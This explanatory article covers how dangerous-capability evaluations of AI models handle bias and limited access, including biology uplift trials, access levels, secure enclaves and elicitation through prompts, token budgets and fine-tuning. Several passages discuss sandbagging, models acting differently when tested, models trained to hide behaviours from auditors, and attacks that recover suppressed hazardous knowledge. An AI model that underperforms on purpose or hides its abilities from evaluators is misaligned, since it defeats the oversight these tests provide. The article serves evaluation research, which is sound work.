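# How evaluators of dangerous AI capabilities handle bias and limited access

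## What does a dangerous-capability evaluation try to establish?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has an ability that could enable severe harm, either because a person misuses the model or because the model itself acts against its operators' intent. Evaluators most often look for help with biological and chemical weapons, skill at cyberattacks, and the ability to automate AI research. Nearly all the models they test are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and write answers, computer code and, increasingly, commands that a computer carries out. The tests concern what a model can do, which can differ from what it will do for an ordinary customer, because developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and some users find ways around the refusals.

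Developers began to tie such tests to their own decisions in 2023. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes its policy of that year as a set of if-then commitments, under which it would introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a certain level of ability. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, first published its own framework that December. A *capability threshold* is the level at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop, and an evaluation tries to establish which side of the threshold a model falls on. Evaluators cannot give a chatbot to an amateur and wait to see whether that person builds a weapon, so they have to infer the answer from what they can measure.

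### From an imagined harm to a decision

Evaluators start with a *threat model*, an account of who would do the harm, by what route, and what stops them today. Many biosecurity specialists worry, for example, that a person with little scientific training could use a language model to make a dangerous virus. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets the threshold at models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's threshold, as quoted in AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, measured against the tools available in 2021. In METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a template for developers, the person is a "nontechnical expert". A model could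 help one of these people a great deal and another hardly at all. Neither company's wording contains a number, and Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet give much detail in advance on which evaluations will determine whether a model has reached the threshold.

The threat model also specifies the barrier that an AI model would have to remove. In biology this is usually taken to be tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain at the bench and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, written for the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026) dispute how high that barrier is. They say a beginner can learn pipetting and sterile technique in days with supervision or weeks without it, whereas learning to diagnose a failure that no manual covers takes years. They argue that the simplest path to misuse needs only the foundational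 skills. Their evidence is professional experience and the large number of students who learn such skills, most of whom presumably had teachers. If they are right, though, a test in which a chatbot fails to teach hand skills offers little reassurance, because a novice could learn them without it.

Next, evaluators build a *proxy task*, a safe and measurable task that stands in for the dangerous one. Question sets are the easiest proxies to run. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about troubleshooting laboratory experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a newer set of 100 tasks, in which models interpret raw data from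 routine experiments.

A high score of this kind shows that a model has the knowledge, but not whether a novice can get at it. Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this with computer-based tasks in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*. Across several biology benchmarks, novices with language models were over 17% accurate, against about 5% for novices with only the internet, which is roughly a fourfold rise in the odds of a right answer. On one benchmark, a long-form virology test, the models made no clear difference. Hindustan Times reports that the assisted novices scored 28% on the Virology Capabilities Test, well below the models alone. That comparison may mix models of different dates, but it suggests that much of a model's knowledge doesn't reach an inexperienced user.

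A proxy that more closely resembles real laboratory work requires far more resources. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran an eight-week trial in which 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks. Together, the tasks model the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to work with language models and the internet, and the other 76 to work with the internet alone. Everyone received objectives but no protocols, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

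What a model shows in a test depends on *elicitation*, the work of getting it to display its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of governments, says that without this work evaluators may miss abilities that a model has but does not display under its default settings. In the Active Site trial, elicitation was largely up to the novices. They had four hours of training in the use of language models and worked without the safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous exchanges, yet 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. Specialists can elicit more of a model's ability. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that for two of its releases the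 company gave outside experts a *helpful-only model*, a version without trained refusals. The experts designed biological scenarios and scored how far the model would help a novice through them.

When the trial ended, 4 of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without (6.6%) had completed the core sequence of tasks. A larger share of people with models succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though chance could account for that gap. People with models also tended to get further through the steps of tasks they did not finish.

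The on-screen scores support a finding that models help novices, but the laboratory result counts against it. Neither study required anyone to buy materials or set up a laboratory from scratch. No rule converts 17% accuracy or a 5% completion rate into "significant help", so the evaluator has to judge whether the evidence meets the threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes the decision that follows an evaluation as a two-stage process. An internal team assesses whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the developer applies safeguards and assesses whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. A model at the High level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm,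 while Critical capability could open new ones, according to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company's Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, with oversight from a board committee.

Developers have acted without proof that a model had crossed a capability threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all tightened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons, Hindustan Times reports. Anthropic's precautions include classifiers, continual attempts to break its own defences, and security controls around the model. OpenAI applied the same reasoning in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had Critical cyber ability. It was also rewriting its framework that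 month, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the framework's 2025 wording may not last.

### Who does the evaluating

Developers' own teams run most dangerous-capability evaluations. They know the model best and can test it during training, but they work for the company that wants to sell it.

*Third-party evaluators* are organisations outside the developer that test its models or review its claims about them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its operators did not give it. SecureBio focuses on biology, and the non-profit Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three jobs that developers give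 such groups: checking the developer's own tests, applying independent methods to the same question, and providing expertise that the developer lacks. Checking is sometimes the only practical option. When OpenAI retrained its open-weight model gpt-oss to find out how dangerous a malicious user could make it, the experiments required more infrastructure than most outsiders have, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to critique its methods and results.

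Governments have evaluators too, chiefly the UK's AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. The British institute's team for chemical and biological risks shares its findings with AI companies, UK officials and allied governments. The institute also works with independent groups such as SecureBio. Its paper *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) presents a test the two built together. All these evaluators depend to some degree on what the developer lets them see, which ranges from a model's answers alone to its internal workings.

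### False negatives and false positives

An evaluation can fail in two ways. One is a *false negative*, a conclusion that the model lacks a capability it has. The developer then releases the model without the safeguards it needs, and anyone who intends harm can get the help that the threshold was meant to identify. If the developer has also published the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it cannot take them back.

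A *false positive* is a conclusion that a model has a capability it lacks. The developer then pays for unnecessary safeguards, filters block legitimate questions from biologists and students, and useful products are delayed. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter 2026 requirements slow its releases. False positives may also lead people to take evaluators' next warning less seriously.

For a weapon that could start a pandemic, missing a real capability is plainly worse than reporting one that isn't there. That explains why developers act when they "cannot rule out" a capability, accepting more false positives in return for fewer false negatives. But a test can rarely rule anything out completely, so a developer that followed this standard strictly would treat almost every capable model as dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum lists the opposite error, "treating absence of evidence as evidence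 of absence", among the common flaws in safety reasoning.

### Random error and bias

The Active Site trial had too few successes to establish that language models do not help novices. Four people succeeded in one group and five in the other, so *random error*, the scatter that chance produces, is very large. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded in both groups. At the observed success rate, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

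More participants would shrink that kind of error. They would not shrink *bias*, which is error that pushes results in one direction and stays when evaluators repeat the same test. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a model would solve 60% of a set of tasks with good elicitation, and that evaluators treat any score above 50% as a sign that it has crossed the threshold. Their prompts are poor, and with those prompts the model solves only 40%. For *n* independent attempts at an underlying success rate *p*, the standard error of the score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives these values for *p* = 0.4:

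| Attempts | Standard error | Where about 95% of scores fall | Chance of a score above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 9.8 points | 21% to 59% | about 15% |
| 100 | 4.9 points | 30% to 50% | about 2% |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | 38% to 42% | practically none |

Increasing the number of attempts from 25 to 2,500 narrows the margin of error to two points either way, but the measured score is still 20 points too low. This shortfall is called the *elicitation gap*. With 25 attempts the evaluators could still reach the right verdict by luck, but with 2,500 they will reach the wrong one.

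The laboratory trial contained an error that more participants would not have removed. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and RAND, a research organisation, re-examined the participants' chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. One task required participants to pick the right DNA fragments before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people in the language-model group who requested materials as having picked correctly. Only 12 of them finished the task, which suggested that the main obstacle was poor hands-on skill. But many had requested several fragments, with the right ones among them. The notebooks show that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That leaves 29 who could have succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step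 may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original analysis.

The main result of the trial stands because it counts finished work, but bad advice from the models may account for many failures that looked like a lack of manual skill. This matters when applying the result to later models, because Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. They expect that a new trial could find a larger benefit, though this is untested. If they are right, a developer who cited the 2025 trial to clear a 2026 model would make a false-negative error, no matter how many people took part in the trial.

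Bias can enter an evaluation in several ways. The model may recognise a test and behave differently, or underperform on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. The analysis may sort results into the wrong categories, as happened with the DNA fragments. Evaluators' expectations influence which tests they design and how large they make them. Even the specialists and practised forecasters whom Hong and colleagues cite were far off; they predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. Assumptions also go out of date. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were essentially chat interfaces, before they could browse the web and run code. Institutional ties can also introduce bias, because evaluators often rely on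 the developer for access and sometimes for money, and OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish.

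## What do evaluators get to see, and what does missing access cost?

Most current third-party evaluations give the evaluator only *black-box access*, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) notes. The evaluator sends prompts to a company's model and reads its responses. With *grey-box access*, the evaluator also sees some of the values the model computes while producing its answer. With *white-box access*, the evaluator can inspect and retrain the whole model.

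In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide access into three parts: depth of access to the model, information about it, such as its training data, and the time evaluators have before release. In their view, none of these can replace another. Evaluators who know everything about the training data may still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, if they can only send prompts. Deep access is also worth little to a team with only a few days to use it.

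### What each kind of access helps to catch

Evaluators can mistake a refusal for an inability. A helpful-only model largely prevents this mistake, provided the developer also switches off the filters that block dangerous prompts and answers. Evaluators also need to see the *system prompt*, the developer's standing instructions to the model, because one of those instructions may have caused the failure. The *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, can help show whether the model lacked the ability or held back.

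Access to *log-probabilities* mainly reduces random error. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draws one. An evaluator who sees only the drawn tokens has to estimate the probabilities by asking repeatedly. Suppose a model gives a correct and dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times has a 90% chance of never seeing that answer. With log-probabilities, the evaluator could detect it in one query if the answer is short. Log-probabilities help less with long tasks, where a model can succeed in many different ways.

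*Fine-tuning*, which is further training of a finished model on examples the evaluator chooses, can reveal abilities that prompting missed. This gives a better estimate of the most a determined user could get from the model. Evaluators can also train a simple classifier on the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it works, to find out whether the model holds information that is missing from its answers. Such classifiers may expose sandbagging too.

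Evaluators who know what a model was trained on can tell which areas to test thoroughly, such as virology if the data included a lot of it. They can also guard against false positives, because a model trained on the test questions can score well from memory. Seeing the developer's internal results helps outside evaluators choose tests that fill gaps, and makes selective reporting harder. A developer that publishes only the scores it obtained with safeguards on makes its model look less dangerous than it would be if someone broke them.

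Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can run existing tests and find obvious problems, but they usually can't design new tests, build the software through which a model uses tools, or repeat failed runs. The likely result is poor elicitation and more false negatives. Some false positives also go uncorrected because nobody has time to check surprising results. If the evaluation runs longer, the developer may keep changing the model, so that the version evaluators tested differs from the one customers get.

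Charnock and colleagues combine the three parts into *access levels*:

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Black-box, with helpful-only versions, chain of thought, versions from earlier in training, and filters on or off | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, log-probabilities, control over how the model draws tokens | White-box: all activations, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct inspection of the filters |
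| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, list of safeguards, the developer's assertions about its own tests | Tool settings, detailed description of the developer's test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for a significant jump in ability, and AL3 when the release decision depends on the evaluation.

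### Access in practice and under the EU Code

In practice, evaluations can fall short of even the lowest level. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had at most a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its 2025 release. METR had four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5, which just meets the 20 business days. OpenAI also attested that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results. This is useful, but METR could not check it without seeing those results.

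Developers have gone further on other items. Some have let outsiders fine-tune models on their own data or view log-probabilities, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of how they work and where they are weak. Charnock and colleagues know of no outside evaluator who has tried white-box methods on a closed model. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, say that some evaluators receive model weights for high-stakes tests, but that these evaluators tend to have close ties to the developer, such as being its employees.

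Anyone can download an open-weight model, test it with private questions, read its activations and retrain it without asking permission. People who intend harm can do the same, so an evaluation of such a model that leaves out fine-tuning misses something real users will do. A developer that publishes a model's weights can still withhold its training data and internal test results.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is the main attempt to set a minimum level of access to closed models. It puts into practice the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of the most capable models. Companies that sign it commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. "Appropriate" can refer to any of three standards. "Best practice" is what model providers already accept as the best way to assess and reduce severe risks, "the state of the art" is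 the forefront of research and technology, and "more innovative" processes go beyond that. Charnock and colleagues interpret these standards as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply.

The Code is firmest on time, treating at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. After a model's release, it also requires signatories to give the evaluators monitoring the model access to its chain of thought and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should have the same access before release, because the security risk is similar. Elsewhere the Code's standard is partly circular, because if best practice means what providers accept, and most providers offer only black-box access, then black-box access is the minimum.

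### What a clean result is worth

Missing access costs most when a test finds nothing. Take an invented case in which evaluators believe, before testing, that there is a 20% chance a model has some dangerous capability. Their test gives a false alarm for 5% of models that lack it. With shallow access the test misses the capability 30% of the time, and with deeper access 5% of the time. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model has the capability despite a clean result:

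*P*(capability given a clean test) = (prior × miss rate) / (prior × miss rate + (1 − prior) × (1 − false-alarm rate))

The sum is easier to follow with 1,000 such models, of which 200 have the capability:

| | Test misses 30% | Test misses 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Models with the capability that test clean | 60 | 10 |
| Models without it that test clean | 760 | 760 |
| Chance of the capability after a clean test | 7.3% | 1.3% |
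| Chance of the capability after an alarm | 78% | 83% |

Deeper access cuts the chance that a model has the capability despite a clean test by a factor of more than five, while a positive result means nearly the same with either level of access. The size of the reduction depends on how likely evaluators thought the capability was before the test. If they had put it at 50%, a clean test would leave a 24% chance with shallow access and a 5% chance with deeper access.

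Deeper access could also produce more false alarms, because evaluators who retrain a model may teach it the capability they are testing for. If the false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 20%, a model that tested negative would still have only a 1.5% chance of having the capability, but just 54% of alarms would be correct.

In practice, evaluators don't know how often their tests miss a capability, because a capability that every test missed doesn't appear in the results. Researchers can measure this miss rate only in models whose capabilities they already know.

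### Does deeper access find more?

Casper, Ezell and colleagues made the best-known case against relying on prompts alone in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). They argued that prompts can reveal a problem but cannot show that none exists, because a model accepts too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. The result therefore depends on which inputs the evaluators think of. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The paper surveyed techniques and did not compare evaluators with different levels of access to the same language model.

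*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access. Black-box tests show how the system behaves in practice, work on any kind of model and carry less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with the view that black-box access is insufficient, since it can be necessary without being enough. In 2024, it was still unclear how much audits would gain from deeper access.

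Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, tested this on a small open model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. They used eight methods to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology and then tried to recover the knowledge in eleven ways. Five used only prompts, while six altered the model's weights or activations. The table gives the share of right answers on a multiple-choice test, where guessing would score about 25%:

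| Version of the model | As tested | After the best prompt attack | After the best attack on the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, nothing suppressed | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Suppressed by representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Suppressed by erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Suppressed by tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The second model still had nearly all of the original's knowledge of the subject, but an evaluator who could only send prompts would have concluded that it knew almost nothing. For the best suppression methods in the study, at most 16 steps of fine-tuning brought such knowledge back. The last method appears to have resisted this better, but Che and colleagues found that it impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

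On the original model, however, prompts did slightly better than tampering. Deeper access helped when something was hiding the knowledge. In this experiment the researchers had hidden it themselves, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about an ordinary commercial model. The gap matters most when a developer claims to have removed a dangerous ability. Che and colleagues note that Meta reportedly did not include tampering attacks in its safety testing before releasing Llama 2 and Llama 3 with open weights.

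A later experiment was less encouraging for white-box tools. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and to avoid confessing it. An AI agent then investigated each model and made ten guesses. It found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat, and in 58.0% with a black-box tool that had the model continue pieces of raw text written by a second AI model. Tools that read or altered activations did worse than the black-box tool, and one meant to steer the model towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%. The agent sometimes hardly used a tool or could not tell useful output from noise.

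These were planted habits, not dangerous capabilities, and none of the white-box tools retrained the model, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Good evidence shows that fine-tuning can recover suppressed knowledge, but the evidence for reading a model's internals is weaker. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data as AL2, so developers could offer it without giving full white-box access. Casper and colleagues had earlier counted all fine-tuning as white-box. Because the labels vary, an evaluation report needs to list exactly what the evaluators could do.

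### Developers' objections

Developers most fear that someone will steal the weights, which would give the thief a working copy, without the company's safeguards, of a model that was expensive to build. They also worry about losing trade secrets, because a skilled evaluator can infer parts of a model's design from its log-probabilities, and one who works with several companies could carry know-how between them. Access also takes staff time, since employees have to set it up, supervise it and answer questions, often just before a release.

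*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, rates different kinds of access to closed models against security risks such as theft, tampering and accidental leaks. It drew on 39 experts, including people from AI companies, evaluation groups and governments, and Google supported the project. The report rates permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access. Read-only access to internals has a high rating for theft. Plain querying is among the safest, but it still has a medium rating for theft because someone could send huge numbers of prompts and train an imitation on the answers.

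The ratings are indicative expert judgements, not counts of what has gone wrong. One of the report's examples is Meta's LLaMA, which appeared in full on a public file-sharing network after Meta gave it to approved researchers in 2023. Meta had given them the model itself, which evaluators rarely need. The ranking still shows a real difficulty, because fine-tuning has the best evidence for uncovering suppressed knowledge, and Hurel and colleagues count it as a change to the model's internals, the category they consider riskiest.

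One proposed answer is a controlled interface, where the evaluator sends instructions and the developer's servers carry out the fine-tuning or analysis, so the weights never leave those servers. OpenAI has let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 this way. Hurel and colleagues recommend confining such work to an isolated environment, logging each session and making credentials expire automatically. But Casper and colleagues warn that some internal quantities could allow an evaluator to reconstruct the weights, and they considered it an unsolved problem to design an interface that is both flexible and secure.

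Evaluators can also work at the developer's offices, as embedded evaluators do. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs over 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. On-site work allows flexible access with less risk of a leak, but it requires travel and supervision. Non-disclosure agreements can cover trade secrets, although developers may have less control over visitors than over employees. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, because rival companies regularly recruit them.

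To save staff time, Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies adopt standard terms and appoint one person to coordinate each evaluation. They concede that the security measures need experienced staff, and a company may have none to spare. Using those measures to answer the first two objections therefore makes the third, about staff time, harder to answer.

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that most of these proposals protect only one side. Evaluators who run tests on a developer's servers expose their questions, and if those questions end up in training data, the test loses its value.

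*Secure enclaves* are meant to keep both the developer's model and the evaluator's test questions private. An enclave is an area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory, so that even the company running the computer can't read it. The chip also signs a fingerprint of the software inside. The developer and the evaluator each check that fingerprint against the code they agreed to run, then the developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the questions. The enclave runs the test, sends out the scores and shuts down.

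The technology has advanced quickly from a small start. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which Anthropic supplied a model and the British institute supplied biology questions. The run took under two hours, but according to Trask and colleagues, the model was GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and the test had five rows of data. In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* still listed it as unknown whether enclaves could handle models with billions of parameters. Trask and colleagues have since used an enclave to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a commercial Google model, on private questions from outside organisations. They put the computing overhead at less than 5%.

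Many of that paper's authors work at Google, which owned the model and ran the cloud computers. The outside organisations therefore had to trust the chip makers not to help Google read the organisations' questions. In this design, the evaluator receives only overall scores, which are enough to compare models. To learn why a model failed, evaluators need to read its individual answers.

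## What does it show when a model fails a dangerous task?

When a model fails a dangerous task, it may lack the ability, or the evaluators may not have brought it out. A model that completes the task without cheating does have the ability, at least under the conditions of the test. A test score is therefore a *lower bound*, meaning that the model can do at least this well. To conclude that a model is below a capability threshold, evaluators need an *upper bound*, a level that its ability does not exceed. No test measures an upper bound directly, so evaluators have to argue for one.

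In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. A prompt is reasonable if it doesn't itself supply the ability. For example, asking a model to translate like a professional is reasonable, but pasting in a French-English dictionary is not. Under this definition, evaluators would have to show that no such prompt exists to show that a model lacks a capability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty and do not prove that a model has a hidden ability.

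### What a series of failures can rule out

Even with a perfect set-up, a model can fail by chance. Suppose it has a success rate *p* on a task and evaluators run the task *n* times, each run independent of the others. The chance that every run fails is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* (upper limit) = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For large *n*, the limit is roughly 3/*n*. The last column of the table shows what the limit would mean for someone who can try 50 times.

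| Runs, all failures | Upper limit on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in 50 attempts at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | practically certain |
| 10 | 26% | practically certain |
| 100 | 3% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |

A model can fail a task a hundred times in a row and still be likely to succeed eventually for a user who keeps trying. How much this matters depends on how far each failure sets the user back. A hacker can often try again within minutes, while an amateur growing a virus may lose weeks.

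The limit also applies only to what the evaluators ran. If the hundred failures came from ten runs on each of ten tasks, the average success rate is at most about 3%, but the rate on any one task could still be 26%. If every run used the same poor prompt, the limit does not apply to runs with a better one.

### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

Elicitation usually starts with the prompt. Evaluators remove ambiguities, put it in a format the model handles well, add a few solved examples or ask for step-by-step reasoning. Then they add tools, such as a web browser, and *scaffolding*, the program that lets a model take one action after another and receive the results. A model with scaffolding is called an agent.

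Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared the effect of such additions to that of training with more computing power. An enhancement has a gain of 5 if it improves performance as much as using five times the computing power in training would. One small model that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools beat GPT-3 on several benchmarks, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computing power to train. Most of the enhancements surveyed had a gain above 5, and some above 20, while the extra training typically used less than 1% as much computing power as the original training. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and the published results they relied on probably favour techniques that worked. They had little confidence in any single estimate.

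METR (2024) measured the effect on 195 tasks, including server repair and science questions. With a simple scaffold, the raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of them, and the June 2023 version, which OpenAI had trained further, succeeded on 30%. METR then improved the tools and prompts, and had the model propose eight actions at each step so that a second model could pick the best. This raised success to 38%, but the gain was small enough that it could be due to chance. Two public agent programs did worse than METR's simplest one with the same model, so a poor scaffold can hide a model's ability.

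Most of the gain in that experiment came from the developer's own training, which is already part of the finished product a third-party evaluator tests. But METR had spent only a day or two prompting the raw model, and it chose tasks likely to show differences between these agents, so the true gap may be smaller than 25 points. The tasks were also not especially dangerous, and OpenAI may have left more room for improvement in areas it had no commercial reason to train.

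Evaluators can also let the model try again. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this with six OpenAI and Anthropic models released between May 2025 and March 2026. A model could submit up to 999 answers in a single run. Counting the best answer instead of the first raised scores by 6.4 points on FrontierMath, which contains expert mathematics problems, and by 17.3 points on Humanity's Last Exam, which contains expert questions from many fields.

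On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 25.2 points with automatic feedback on whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points without it. Whether such feedback is realistic depends on the threat model. A hacker soon learns whether a break-in worked, but someone following a laboratory protocol may not find a mistake until much later. Even without feedback, counting the best answer is generous, because a real user would have to recognise which answer was best. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, success fell on most benchmarks.

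### Larger token budgets

Evaluations cap the number of tokens a model may read and write during a task, partly to save money. A model that reaches the cap counts as having failed, even if it was making progress. McFadyen and colleagues raised the caps on five benchmarks well above the usual levels and let models summarise their earlier work when it grew too long:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Raised budget | Average gain in points |
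|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from just 12 problems, and the gains differed widely between models. The two software benchmarks already had large token budgets, which helps explain why they gained so little. HealthBench scores hardly changed with more than 600 times the usual budget, so more tokens don't improve results on every benchmark.

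Larger token budgets help models a great deal with hacking. AISI and Irregular, a security company, tested models on private cyber tasks with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, and models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. An attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60, which many attackers could afford. Evaluators pay much more in total because they need many tasks and several attempts at each. AISI cautions that it ran too few attempts to estimate success rates precisely.

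A token cap also distorts comparisons between models. Evaluators often summarise a model's ability as a *time horizon*, the length of task it can complete with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens lifts the 80% horizon of the best models on its cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. The longest of those tasks takes a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour figure relies on a fitted curve. The direction of the effect is still well supported, because longer tasks need more tokens and a fixed cap cuts them off first. One of AISI's simulated networks takes an expert about 20 hours to break into, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

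Newer models gain more from a large token budget than older ones do. AISI finds that the trend in cyber ability over the past year is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who keeps the same token cap to make results comparable therefore underestimates both the latest model and the pace of progress.

### Fine-tuning

Greenblatt and colleagues studied when fine-tuning recovers an ability that prompts miss. They needed models whose hidden abilities they already knew, so they trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the full ability without the password.

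On tasks that required long answers, such as writing code or solving mathematics problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples. Demonstrations from one branch of mathematics also recovered ability in the others. But when a weaker model wrote the demonstrations, performance often stayed far below the true level, however many were used. Greenblatt and colleagues say this weakens the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on answers from an earlier Claude.

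Without demonstrations, evaluators can use reinforcement learning, rewarding the model's own correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden coding ability but worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak at mathematics that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward.

These experiments support using fine-tuning to uncover hidden abilities when experts can demonstrate the task, as they can for much of the biology a novice would need. They offer less support when a model surpasses the people testing it, because nobody can then write good demonstrations. The researchers had also hidden the abilities in a simple way. In a toy experiment, unlocking an ability took two to four times as much data when small models had been trained from the start to hide it. A model that underperforms on purpose might be even harder to unlock.

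### From a lower bound to an upper bound

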